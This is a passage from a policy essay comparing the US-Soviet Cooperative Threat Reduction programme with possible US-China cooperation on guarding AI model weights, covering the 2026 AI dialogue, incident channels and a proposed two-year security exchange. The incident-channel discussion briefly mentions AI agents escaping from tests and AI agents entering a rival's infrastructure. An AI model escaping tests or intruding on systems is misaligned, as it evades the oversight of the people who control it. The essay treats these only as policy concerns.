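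Engineers who know each other can sometimes share protective methods with less disclosure. A Chinese engineer might describe an imaginary network with the same problem as the real one, and an American might reply that a particular fix tends to fail. The warhead engineers used this approach to share experience that neither side could have published. But the process takes time. Six years passed between the joint experiments of 1988 and the formal agreement, and AI companies have replaced several generations of models in less time.

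AI researchers start with more personal contact than the weapons engineers had. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Americans and Chinese collaborate on research more than any other two nationalities, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in China since 1998, and a team there published one of the most important neural network designs in 2015. But most of the people who write papers together don't guard model weights, and a security engineer at Anthropic and one at Alibaba may never have had a reason to meet.

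## How political goodwill sustained the programme and then ended it

Engineers from rival states can work together only while both governments allow it. For two decades, Cooperative Threat Reduction needed money from Congress and access from Russia every year. It nearly lost one or the other several times, and eventually it lost both.

### What Congress had to provide

A lack of political support nearly stopped the programme from starting. In the autumn of 1991 Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed moving $1 billion from the defence budget into aid for the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because their colleagues feared that voters would punish them for sending money abroad during a recession. Later that month the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the smaller Nunn-Lugar version, which its sponsors had presented as a way to destroy weapons that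 could kill Americans.

Congress kept judging the programme by that standard. In the second half of the 1990s it barred the Pentagon from using the money to house Russian officers or convert arms factories to civilian production, since both looked too much like foreign aid. In fiscal years 2000 and 2001 it also refused to fund construction of a nerve agent destruction plant at Shchuchye, in western Siberia, partly because it doubted that Russia would pay its share. The plant opened in 2009, and the United States eventually contributed roughly $1 billion, about a third of the cost.

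The certification requirements delayed new projects even when the White House supported the work. In 2002 the Bush administration decided it could not certify that Russia was committed to its arms control obligations, because it doubted Russia's honesty about chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled for much of that year until Congress let the president waive the requirement. Congress repealed the conditions in 2007, sixteen years after imposing them.

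### What Russia had to provide

Russia had to renew the umbrella agreement every seven years, and between renewals its officials had to grant visas, customs clearance, tax exemptions and land permits. The two governments signed the second extension in June 2006, but the Russian president did not sign the law ratifying it until July 2008. In 2003, a quarrel over liability had ended a separate agreement on civilian jobs in Russia's closed nuclear cities.

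One of the expensive failures was a plant in Siberia to dispose of fuel from dismantled missiles. The United States spent nearly $100 million on it, but in early 2002 Russian officials told the Americans that they had already used the fuel for space launches. Russia had never made a binding promise to supply the fuel.

Even the programme's sponsors could run into trouble when they visited Russia. In August 2005 Lugar and Barack Obama, then a new senator, visited a site near Perm where the United States was helping to pay for destroying missiles. Border guards held them at the airport for about three hours and demanded to search their plane.

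### The decline from 2010 to 2014

Russia began to withdraw well before its annexation of Crimea. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to leave the Moscow science centre, which later moved to Kazakhstan. On 10 October 2012 the foreign ministry announced that Russia would not extend the umbrella agreement in its existing form. It said Russia now spent much more of its own money on disarmament and wanted a more modern legal basis for cooperation.

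Russian officials also objected to being treated as dependants. They had a point, since both the aid and the inspections went one way. Russia had little choice but to accept these terms in 1992. By 2006 oil revenue had allowed it to repay its Soviet-era debt to Western governments early, and it found terms written for a bankrupt country embarrassing.

On 14 June 2013, days before the old agreement expired, the United States and Russia signed a narrower replacement. It put the remaining work under a 2003 multilateral agreement on nuclear waste and safety in Russia. The Energy Department could keep helping to protect nuclear material, but Russia would destroy its missiles and chemical weapons without more American help. The change ended most of the Pentagon's work in the country, though some American officials called it a new stage of the partnership.

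Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and in April the Energy Department suspended most cooperation with Russia on nuclear energy and science. In November Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, told the Americans that it planned no new security contracts for 2015. In December Congress barred the Energy Department from using its non-proliferation money for new contracts with Russia, unless the Secretary of Energy found that a project served national security. The annual defence act also restricted military cooperation.

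On 16 December, officials meeting in Moscow recorded the end of nearly all joint work on protecting nuclear material inside Russia, both in the closed nuclear cities and at civilian sites. Russia and the United States continued some joint work on returning highly enriched uranium from research reactors in other countries.

Each government blamed the other. Russian officials said they were still willing to work as equals and pointed to the American suspension in April. The Obama administration had wanted to keep protecting nuclear material, because a theft would endanger Americans whatever Russia did in Ukraine. That reasoning was sound by the donor's test, but Russia no longer accepted the help, and Congress no longer wanted to fund it because many members objected to paying a government that had just seized part of a neighbouring country.

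The annexation of Crimea therefore explains the timing of the last step better than the decline itself. Russia had rejected the old terms seventeen months earlier, when relations were poor but not hostile. A programme designed around a recipient's weakness was likely to have its terms rejected once the recipient recovered.

### Results that lasted and results that needed upkeep

Some of the programme's results lasted regardless of how the two presidents got along. A missile that workers cut up in 1998 was still in pieces in 2015, and the uranium from Project Sapphire had become reactor fuel. Other results began to deteriorate as soon as people stopped working on them.

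| Result | What happens without further work |
|---|---|
| Destroyed missiles and silos | They stay destroyed, though the owner can build new ones |
| Uranium removed from Kazakhstan | It stays out of reach |
| Warheads moved from Ukraine to Russia | They stay out of Ukraine but still need guarding in Russia |
| Fences, cameras and sensors | They wear out and need repairs |
| Material accounting | The records go out of date |
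| Trained guards | They retire, and someone has to train their successors |
| American audits | They stop |

In 2002 Congress told the Energy Department to aim for a system of nuclear security that Russia could sustain without American money by 1 January 2013. Russia could afford to do so by then, but without American audits, nobody outside its government knows how well it has maintained the equipment since 2014 or whether security has worsened.

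Russia did keep up some work it wanted to finish. In September 2017, four years after American help ended, international inspectors confirmed that it had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of chemical weapons. It may not have declared everything, since Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury the following March. A commercial deal that had made money for both sides for twenty years also outlived the umbrella agreement by a few months. Under it, Russia turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into fuel for American power stations and sent the last shipment in late 2013.

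The length of a task affects how much goodwill it needs. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one government pulls out. Cooperation then lasts n years with probability

P = 0.9ⁿ

If political goodwill has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it lasts is 59 per cent for five years, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty. The 10 per cent is invented, and real breakdowns are not evenly spaced but tend to follow elections, wars and scandals. Still, the Americans needed goodwill for only about four weeks to repack Kazakhstan's uranium, while guarding a Russian plutonium store requires it indefinitely.

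Safeguards also differ in who has to maintain them. Russian crews can repair an American-made fence if Moscow pays them, but an audit or an exchange of warnings needs both governments to take part, so either can end it quickly.

### How long AI measures would last

Nearly everything rivals might do together to protect AI would need upkeep. Cutting a missile into pieces eliminates it permanently, but there is no equivalent for a model because nobody can confirm that every copy is gone.

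| AI measure | What would remain if cooperation stopped |
|---|---|
| Deleting a dangerous model | Nothing that the other side could confirm |
| Destroying old chips | The chips stay destroyed, but newer ones replace them |
| Repairing a software flaw | The repair, until someone finds another flaw |
| Publishing a security standard | The text, which goes out of date as attackers improve |
| Limiting outgoing data | Whatever limit the laboratory chooses to keep |
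| Vetting staff | Whatever checks the laboratory chooses to keep |
| Tracking chips | A list that becomes less accurate each month |
| Reporting incidents | Old reports and a telephone that may go unanswered |

Destroying chips is the closest equivalent to destroying missiles. Scrapping $5 billion worth of H100s would be a real sacrifice, but the effect would fade as both countries installed faster chips. Neither country has offered to scrap chips it still wants to use.

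Shared knowledge can outlast good relations. If an American company taught a Chinese laboratory to require two people's approval for access to its weights, Washington could not withdraw that knowledge if relations soured. The laboratory would still have to enforce the rule every day, but it would not need American permission or spare parts to do so. This is an advantage for a donor that expects relations to break down, provided the knowledge was safe to share.

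Incident reporting is much more fragile, because its value depends on states continuing to report. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs. China declined, although a telephone line for such calls existed.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up something like that telephone line for AI. American officials proposed it when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The two governments had also held official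 talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, without result.

Trump and Xi endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists two commitments: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both under the name "Super Intelligence". China's account added that AI must stay under human control.

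Neither government defined "incident". According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether the word would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. The definition matters for theft because a channel limited to AI agents that escape from tests would not oblige anyone to disclose that a gang had copied a laboratory's weights.

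On 10 November Bessent said the coming talks would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

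Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it does not address protecting model weights.

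It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened or what it had produced, so the public record contains only an agreement to set up the channel. The two sides may have postponed the round, held it quietly or decided that the discussions in Shenzhen were enough.

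### How much goodwill there is now

Relations between the United States and China are warmer than they were during the trade war of 2025. Trump and Xi have met three times this year, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and expect to meet again in Miami this month. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that military officials from the two countries held talks on crisis communication in Washington at the start of November and on safety at sea in Shanghai two weeks later. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's senior policy official, says Washington wants "strategic stability". But a memorandum on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, and American officials are divided over it.

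Much of the AI dialogue depends on Trump and Xi. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump tells Xi that there will never be a problem as long as the two of them are in charge. Trump has two years left in office, and his party has just lost seats in the midterm elections. Cooperative Threat Reduction survived three changes of president in Washington because it had a law, a budget and a long-term agreement, none of which the AI dialogue has.

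American and Chinese talks on AI also share diplomatic channels with a trade dispute. The current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States only until 27 January. Washington also plans a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. The umbrella agreement gave engineers seven years between renewals, while American and Chinese officials working on AI may have to worry about whether they will still be talking in seven weeks.

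New American chip controls came days before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts named the controls, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington as the main tests of the thaw. The summit survived a scandal at Nvidia involving an alleged Chinese spy. That is mildly encouraging, given that the Cox Report ended the laboratory exchanges in 1999, although the Nvidia affair did not begin inside a joint programme.

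### No trust and no way to check

Sceptics of an AI agreement with China argue, largely correctly, that the two governments don't trust each other and cannot verify what the other does. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale, and Beijing accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel include no enforcement or verification. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who supports talks, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

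The history of Cooperative Threat Reduction only partly answers the objection that rival states distrust each other too much to cooperate on AI. Washington and Moscow did not trust each other in 1992 either, but American officials could visit a missile base and count the cut-up missiles. No comparable evidence exists for model weights, so an agreement to delete or limit models would depend on trust that the rivals lack.

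Rivals need less trust to exchange warnings. If China told the United States that a criminal group was using a particular flaw to break into laboratories, American engineers could check their own systems for it within hours, whatever they believed about China's intentions. But a government might send a false warning to hide its own operation or to learn how its rival responds, so officials would have to treat every warning as a tip to investigate.

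Lonergan classes the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps rivals take to make their conduct clearer to each other. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University makes a similarly modest case in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). She thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible, but Trump and Xi could create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said at a security conference in Beijing that the need for cooperation was growing.

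Christopher LaRoche gives the most practical reason in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article quoted by The Straits Times. If one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would show that it had not ordered an attack.

Expectations in Beijing are higher. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, says that people working on the issue in both countries are more optimistic than they were a few months ago. It calls for deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Imposing those consequences would require the verification that the sceptics say is missing.

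The governments may also have little to report. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main obstacle is that AI companies in neither country currently provide the information a safety channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires them to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal testing centre has an annual budget of $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has more power over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Each government can fix the gaps in its own system without the other's consent, and those fixes would survive a break in relations.

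China has a complaint similar to Russia's. When Amodei called in September for cooperation with China on slowing AI development, he also called for keeping advanced chips from it. ABC News reports that the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" and that Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook". China resents being asked to cooperate by people who say they want it to stay behind. American officials could avoid treating China as a dependant, which Russia resented, by making an exchange reciprocal. They can't resolve the complaint about staying behind while the chip controls remain, though they could keep the subject out of the engineers' meetings.

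### Contacts that predate a crisis

The Soviet case supports starting early, since the joint test-site experiments of 1988 took place three years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Without the contacts made through those experiments, Congress could still have paid for fences in 1992, but the harder conversations about warheads would probably have started later.

Old contacts can also be useful after a formal programme ends. In September 2013, three months after the umbrella agreement expired, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Cooperative Threat Reduction helped pay for equipment on an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, which neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals at sea. The crew finished in August 2014, five months after Russia annexed Crimea. Twenty years of joint work on chemical weapons may have made it easier to agree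 on the plan, but both governments also had their own strong reasons to want it.

Early contact did not prevent the Chinese laboratory exchanges from ending in 1999. The contacts that last longest tend to be routine and useful to both sides. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to review dangerous encounters between their ships, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both navies benefited from the meetings because a collision could kill sailors on either side.

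## Which parts of the programme could be used for AI

American and Soviet naval officers could keep meeting through the war in Afghanistan partly because the meetings required little from either side. Cooperative Threat Reduction required far more from both governments, but it combined several kinds of work that can be done separately. For example, a government can warn a rival about a criminal gang without paying for the rival's security fences.

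The table divides the programme into seven functions, including the laboratory exchanges that ran alongside it, and applies each to AI. The last column gives the premise most likely to fail for each function.

| Function | AI asset | Who would act | Access needed | Sign of failure | Premise most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a rival's security | Weights on a laboratory's servers | Donor government and its contractors | Auditors in the server rooms | Equipment missing or unused at an audit | The rival accepts the help |
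| Joint custody | A retired model, or stored chips | Guards or key-holders from both countries | Permanent presence | A broken seal, or for weights perhaps nothing | The rival accepts the help |
| Removal or destruction | Chips | The owner, with witnesses | A count before and after | "Destroyed" chips turn up in use | The rival accepts the help |
| Standards and training | Staff and their methods | Security engineers | A classroom | A laboratory fails its own tests | The donor knows something useful |
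| Incident warning | News of thefts and software flaws | Officials, using company reports | None | An attack the other side knew about | Both sides fear the same harm |
| Joint research | Protective software and devices | Universities and companies | A test network | Hired testers break the tool | The rival gains little else |
| Help to third countries | Weights and chips held abroad | Either rival, or both | Whatever the host allows | Missing chips or a leaked model | The host accepts the help |

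### Money, custody and destruction

CTR is best known for paying for a rival's security, but this is the part of the programme that suits AI least. Chinese laboratories can pay for their own security, and neither government is likely to let the other's auditors inspect it. Each government could instead agree to subsidise security at its own laboratories, much as each side paid its own share in the Chinese lab-to-lab exchange. The subsidies would offset laboratories' tendency to spend too little on preventing harm to other people. But a subsidy for a secure data centre also helps pay for a facility that can train models, so a rival would have good reason to prefer subsidies for measures such as background checks and searches at the door.

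CTR did not achieve joint custody. The United States helped pay for the plutonium store at Mayak, but Russia ran it. Two governments could share custody of an AI model by splitting its encryption key so that neither could decrypt the model alone. No laboratory would accept this for a model it sells, because the rival government could shut down the business by withholding its half of the key. A laboratory might accept it for a retired model that is too dangerous to run but too useful to researchers to delete. Even then, the owner could have kept an unencrypted copy, and the other government would have no way to find out.

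Destruction makes sense only for chips. A data centre could shred its retired chips instead of selling them, and its own government could check the serial numbers, so no foreigner would have to enter the building. This would keep some second-hand chips away from criminals, but it would not achieve much while criminals can rent newer ones.

### Training, warnings and tools

The other functions the two countries could carry out between themselves don't require foreigners in a working laboratory, and there is some official interest in them. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His wording could cover theft, rental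 or download, but the goal he describes is close to that of CTR.

Security training is easy to arrange, but the donor may never learn whether anyone uses it. The clearest sign of failure would be the theft of a model, which the laboratory might not disclose.

A warning about a theft could be useful without revealing much about the model. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers that a gang has copied its model's weights. It could tell the United States the date, whether the model is good at cyberattacks or biology, and the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. American cloud companies could then search their systems for exact copies without seeing the original. But a thief who changes a single number in the file also changes the hash, and a cloud company can't read a file that its customer has encrypted. The laboratory would also have to admit the theft, which most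 companies would rather not do.

Joint research would have to end in a published design that each country builds for itself, because neither government would let its laboratories protect their model weights with the other's software. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models.

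### How existing proposals compare

No published proposal appears to name Nunn-Lugar as its model for AI. Existing proposals mostly resemble either an exchange of methods or an arms control treaty. An arms control treaty limits what a state may own or do, while CTR helped a state guard or destroy what it already had. The United States could help Russia move and store warheads whether or not a treaty limited them. In Senate testimony published by NTI, a witness pointed out that no arms control treaty had ever covered tactical nuclear weapons.

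MacCarthy and Schonander make the narrowest proposal. They want technical experts from government agencies to meet regularly and compare how they test AI models and reduce the dangers. The first subjects would be cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would take steps in return for the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Their example is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions. Both presidents already wanted this, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say it.

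They reject a suggestion by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim to constrain AI development in both countries. They also think it is too soon for industry analyst Paul Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, including one on model theft. Their proposal resembles the laboratory exchanges with China in the 1990s more than CTR itself, since it involves no donor money and no access to sites. They don't discuss the problem that if neither government promises anything, nobody can say after two years whether the exchange has failed.

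Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, wrote a much broader plan with help from an AI model called Astra, though he doubts that politics will allow it. His Strategic AI Dialogue would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge. The plan includes incident notification and, where appropriate, joint research, both of which are CTR functions. It also seeks "narrowly tailored bilateral understandings", which could turn into arms control. The agenda runs from nuclear command to unemployment, and the proposed participants include some 18 American agencies, so the dialogue could easily neglect the protection of model weights.

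A RAND paper takes a more tentative approach. According to *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about it, the paper's premise is that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests. The paper proposes five lines of effort to that end. Contingency planning could prepare the way for CTR or arms control, and American officials can begin it without China's consent.

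At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. All four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would find existing chips, move them into monitored facilities, track new ones and check what the chips were computing.

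The treaty would ban training runs starting at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in China's draft export rules and the Illinois law. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them would reach the limit in 29 days. A gang with 16 chips would need about five years to reach it, but could run a stolen model immediately.

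The treaty is a form of arms control, because its purpose is to stop owners from using their chips as they like. It would also move the chips into fewer buildings, much as CTR consolidated nuclear material so that there were fewer places to guard. This would make the chips harder to steal, though only as a side effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

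Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue propose rules for military AI, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The rules are a form of arms control. The hotline belongs with what Lonergan calls confidence-building measures, and CTR had no real equivalent.

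China is more likely to accept the modest proposals. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks Beijing may see ambitious deals as a disguised attempt to contain it. He considers China's nuclear policy the better guide to its behaviour in AI, because China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. He recommends starting with one or two tractable subjects.

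### CTR outside the former Soviet Union

CTR became less ambitious in its dealings with rivals but expanded to more countries. In 2003 Congress first allowed the Pentagon to spend a limited amount of the programme's money outside the former Soviet Union. Albania had about 16 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly mustard, in a bunker left over from its communist years. The United States paid to destroy them, and the work was complete in July 2007. Libya finished destroying its mustard-filled munitions with American help in early 2014.

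Most of the later recipients had no such weapons. CTR paid for sensors on Jordan's borders, a coastal surveillance centre in the Philippines, and safer storage for disease samples in many countries. The programme was now closing routes that smugglers or terrorists might use, and it worked mostly with friendly governments, which had less reason than Russia to fear that American engineers were gathering intelligence on their weapons.

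Rivals may still object to help given to another country. Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons at laboratories that CTR had supported in Georgia and Ukraine, and in 2022 Chinese officials repeated the claim about Ukraine. The United Nations said it knew of no such weapons programme. An American-funded secure data centre in Vietnam or Kazakhstan could attract similar accusations, whatever it contained.

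Third countries matter for model weights because an AI company may keep copies of a model in data centres on several continents to serve customers there quickly. A thief needs to break into only one of them. If n sites each have a probability p of theft in a year, and the risks are independent, the probability that at least one loses the weights is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an invented example, ten sites with a 1 per cent risk each have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent. If one of them is poorly run and has a 5 per cent risk, the combined risk rises to 13.2 per cent. A company with excellent security in California should therefore care about security at a rented building in Malaysia.

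The company can fix this itself by keeping its most dangerous models in its own country or renting data centres from more reliable owners. Governments can help more where a third country has its own developers, as France does, or where criminals obtain chips through local front companies. CTR's border work is the closest precedent. American and Chinese specialists could each train customs officers to recognise AI servers, though they would probably disagree about which buyers were illegitimate.

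### Security conditions on chips for the Gulf

The United States already attaches security conditions to AI hardware in the Gulf. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under security assurances the companies had negotiated with both governments. G42 had already promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates committed to bringing its security rules closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

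Under CTR, the United States paid for security in Russia and then had to ask for access. In the Gulf arrangements, the buyer pays, and the United States can insist on security because it controls the supply of chips. If chips go missing, it can refuse to license the next shipment, whereas its only comparable threat against Russia was to stop helping.

The closer nuclear precedent is the civilian nuclear trade. American law requires countries that buy reactors or fuel from the United States to protect the material and accept safeguards on it. The United Arab Emirates went further in its 2009 agreement with the United States and promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, both of which can yield material for a bomb. It got reactors in return, although it bought them from South Korea.

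China could not join the Gulf arrangements, since one of their main purposes is to keep American chips away from China. Conditions on sales also work only while the buyer has no good alternative. If Huawei's chips improve enough, a Gulf company that dislikes American reporting requirements could buy those instead, and China could set its own conditions or none.

The likely result is two groups of countries with different suppliers and different security rules. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country can manage misuse of very advanced AI by rogue actors alone. On that view, both suppliers would benefit from requiring the same minimum protection against criminals, even if each enforced it only on its own customers. They currently have no forum for setting that minimum. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments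 launched in November 2024, left China out.

### A two-year exchange on protecting weights

A first joint programme could combine training, warnings and a little research. For example, the two governments could run a two-year exchange on protecting model weights from criminals, terrorists and corrupt employees. That level of protection corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale of laboratory security. The dates, staff numbers and costs below are illustrative.

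In the first three months, the Commerce Department would list in writing what American staff could discuss, so that companies did not have to guess what export law allowed. China would do the same for its own staff. In the same period, the teams would agree on what counted as a theft and what counted as an incident.

The two sides would need matching delegations. MacCarthy and Schonander recall that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Each side should therefore see a list of the other's participants and their jobs before the first meeting. Asia Society adds that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-up, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

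The American testing centre, CAISI, could lead the American team and bring in security engineers from companies. It could also borrow staff from Sandia National Laboratories, which managed exchanges with Chinese nuclear scientists in the 1990s. Sandia's *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests that the laboratory is interested in the subject. On the Chinese side, the Ministry of Public Security already regulates company networks, but it is also a police force, and Congress would be more comfortable with a standards institute. Bishop wants intelligence services and the Chinese military in his dialogue because civilian regulators can't deal with some of the gravest risks, but these organisations would also be among the most likely to attempt the thefts that the exchange is meant to prevent.

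The engineers would hold three workshops between the fourth and ninth months to work through invented cases, such as a gang that bribes a night-shift technician or a contractor who keeps his password after leaving. Each team would bring an imaginary network with realistic faults, so that nobody would have to describe a real one.

The main work would take place from the tenth month to the eighteenth, in a mock data centre in a third country such as Singapore. It would hold no AI model, only a file of random numbers as large as a trillion-parameter model. Engineers from both countries would set up the defences, and hired testers would try to copy the file. The result would be easy to measure. If the connection carries r bits per second, the file is S bits long and the defenders need t seconds to notice and cut the connection, the thief gets away with the fraction

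f = r × t / S

If the connection were limited to 100 megabits per second and the theft took two hours to detect, the testers would get 9 per cent of the file. At one gigabit per second, they would get 90 per cent. The teams could then find out whether it was cheaper to slow the connection or to detect the theft sooner, and publish the answer. They would also let testers act as a bribed insider who carries the file out on a drive, because the formula does not cover that kind of theft.

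In the last six months, each government would check its own laboratories against the resulting list of protections and tell the other only how many had passed. The two sides would also practise sending warnings every month, and would decide whether to renew the exchange.

| Item | Cost over two years |
|---|---|
| 40 full-time staff, 20 from each country, at $400,000 a year each | $32 million |
| Mock data centre | $12 million |
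| Hired testers | $6 million |
| Legal and counter-intelligence review | $6 million |
| Meetings, travel and translation | $4 million |
| Total | $60 million |

If the two countries split the cost equally, each would pay $15 million a year. That is about 4 per cent of what the Pentagon requested for CTR in 2016, but it equals CAISI's annual budget, so Congress would have to provide new money. If a theft would cost the United States $200 billion, lowering its probability by 0.015 percentage points would justify the American share. The expense is therefore trivial under the donor's test, and any harm from leaked secrets would matter far more.

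The exchange would therefore exclude real model weights, real network plans and the exact warning signs that laboratories look for in employees. It would also exclude research on how models work and tests of dangerous capabilities, because Bucknall and colleagues and RAND warn that both can help developers build stronger models. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude three political subjects from any such talks: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its own models. Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

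The exchange also would not include a promise not to steal from each other. During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side would let the other judge its intentions. A similar promise about model weights would probably lead to accusations within months and end the engineers' work.

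Either government could end the exchange at any time, but they could agree in advance on when to do so:

- A participant tries to recruit another, or collects information outside the agreed list.
- Someone uses a flaw that a participant disclosed in the exchange to attack a real laboratory before it can make repairs.
- One side misses two warning drills in a row without explanation.
- By the eighteenth month, the testers are still getting as much of the file as they did at the start.

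Political crises could also interrupt cooperation. Kimmel notes that China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. The governments could agree that a dispute over another issue may postpone a workshop but not the monthly drill. They might ignore that rule in a serious crisis, but the engineers would keep whatever they had already learned.

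### The American objection

A critic in Congress could say that the United States would be training the people who guard Chinese models against American intelligence. China would also learn how American engineers think about defence, which would help it break into American systems.

The best reply is that the exchange would stop at SL3, the level that protects against gangs and corrupt employees. It would include nothing secret, and a leading intelligence agency should by definition still be able to defeat SL3. This does not fully answer the critic, because a limit on outgoing data slows down American spies as well as thieves, and a laboratory that gets used to checking its connections may not stop at SL3. But Chinese companies can read about these protections without American help, so the exchange would bring forward a loss that American intelligence probably faces anyway.

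Some former officials argue instead that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument might persuade Congress, but it would confirm Beijing's suspicion that the talks are a way to gather intelligence. The visits to Lop Nur support both the officials' view and the suspicion, since the Americans learned a good deal about Chinese weapons there. If an administration defended the exchange as a source of intelligence, it would be harder for Chinese engineers to take part.

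### The Chinese objection

China's government could object that the United States wants to inspect and limit Chinese AI while denying China chips. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’* warns that Washington could use the language of arms control to create international rules that preserve its present lead. The newspaper was responding to a speech in Shanghai by former US Treasury secretary Robert Rubin, who had urged both countries to learn from Cold War arms control.

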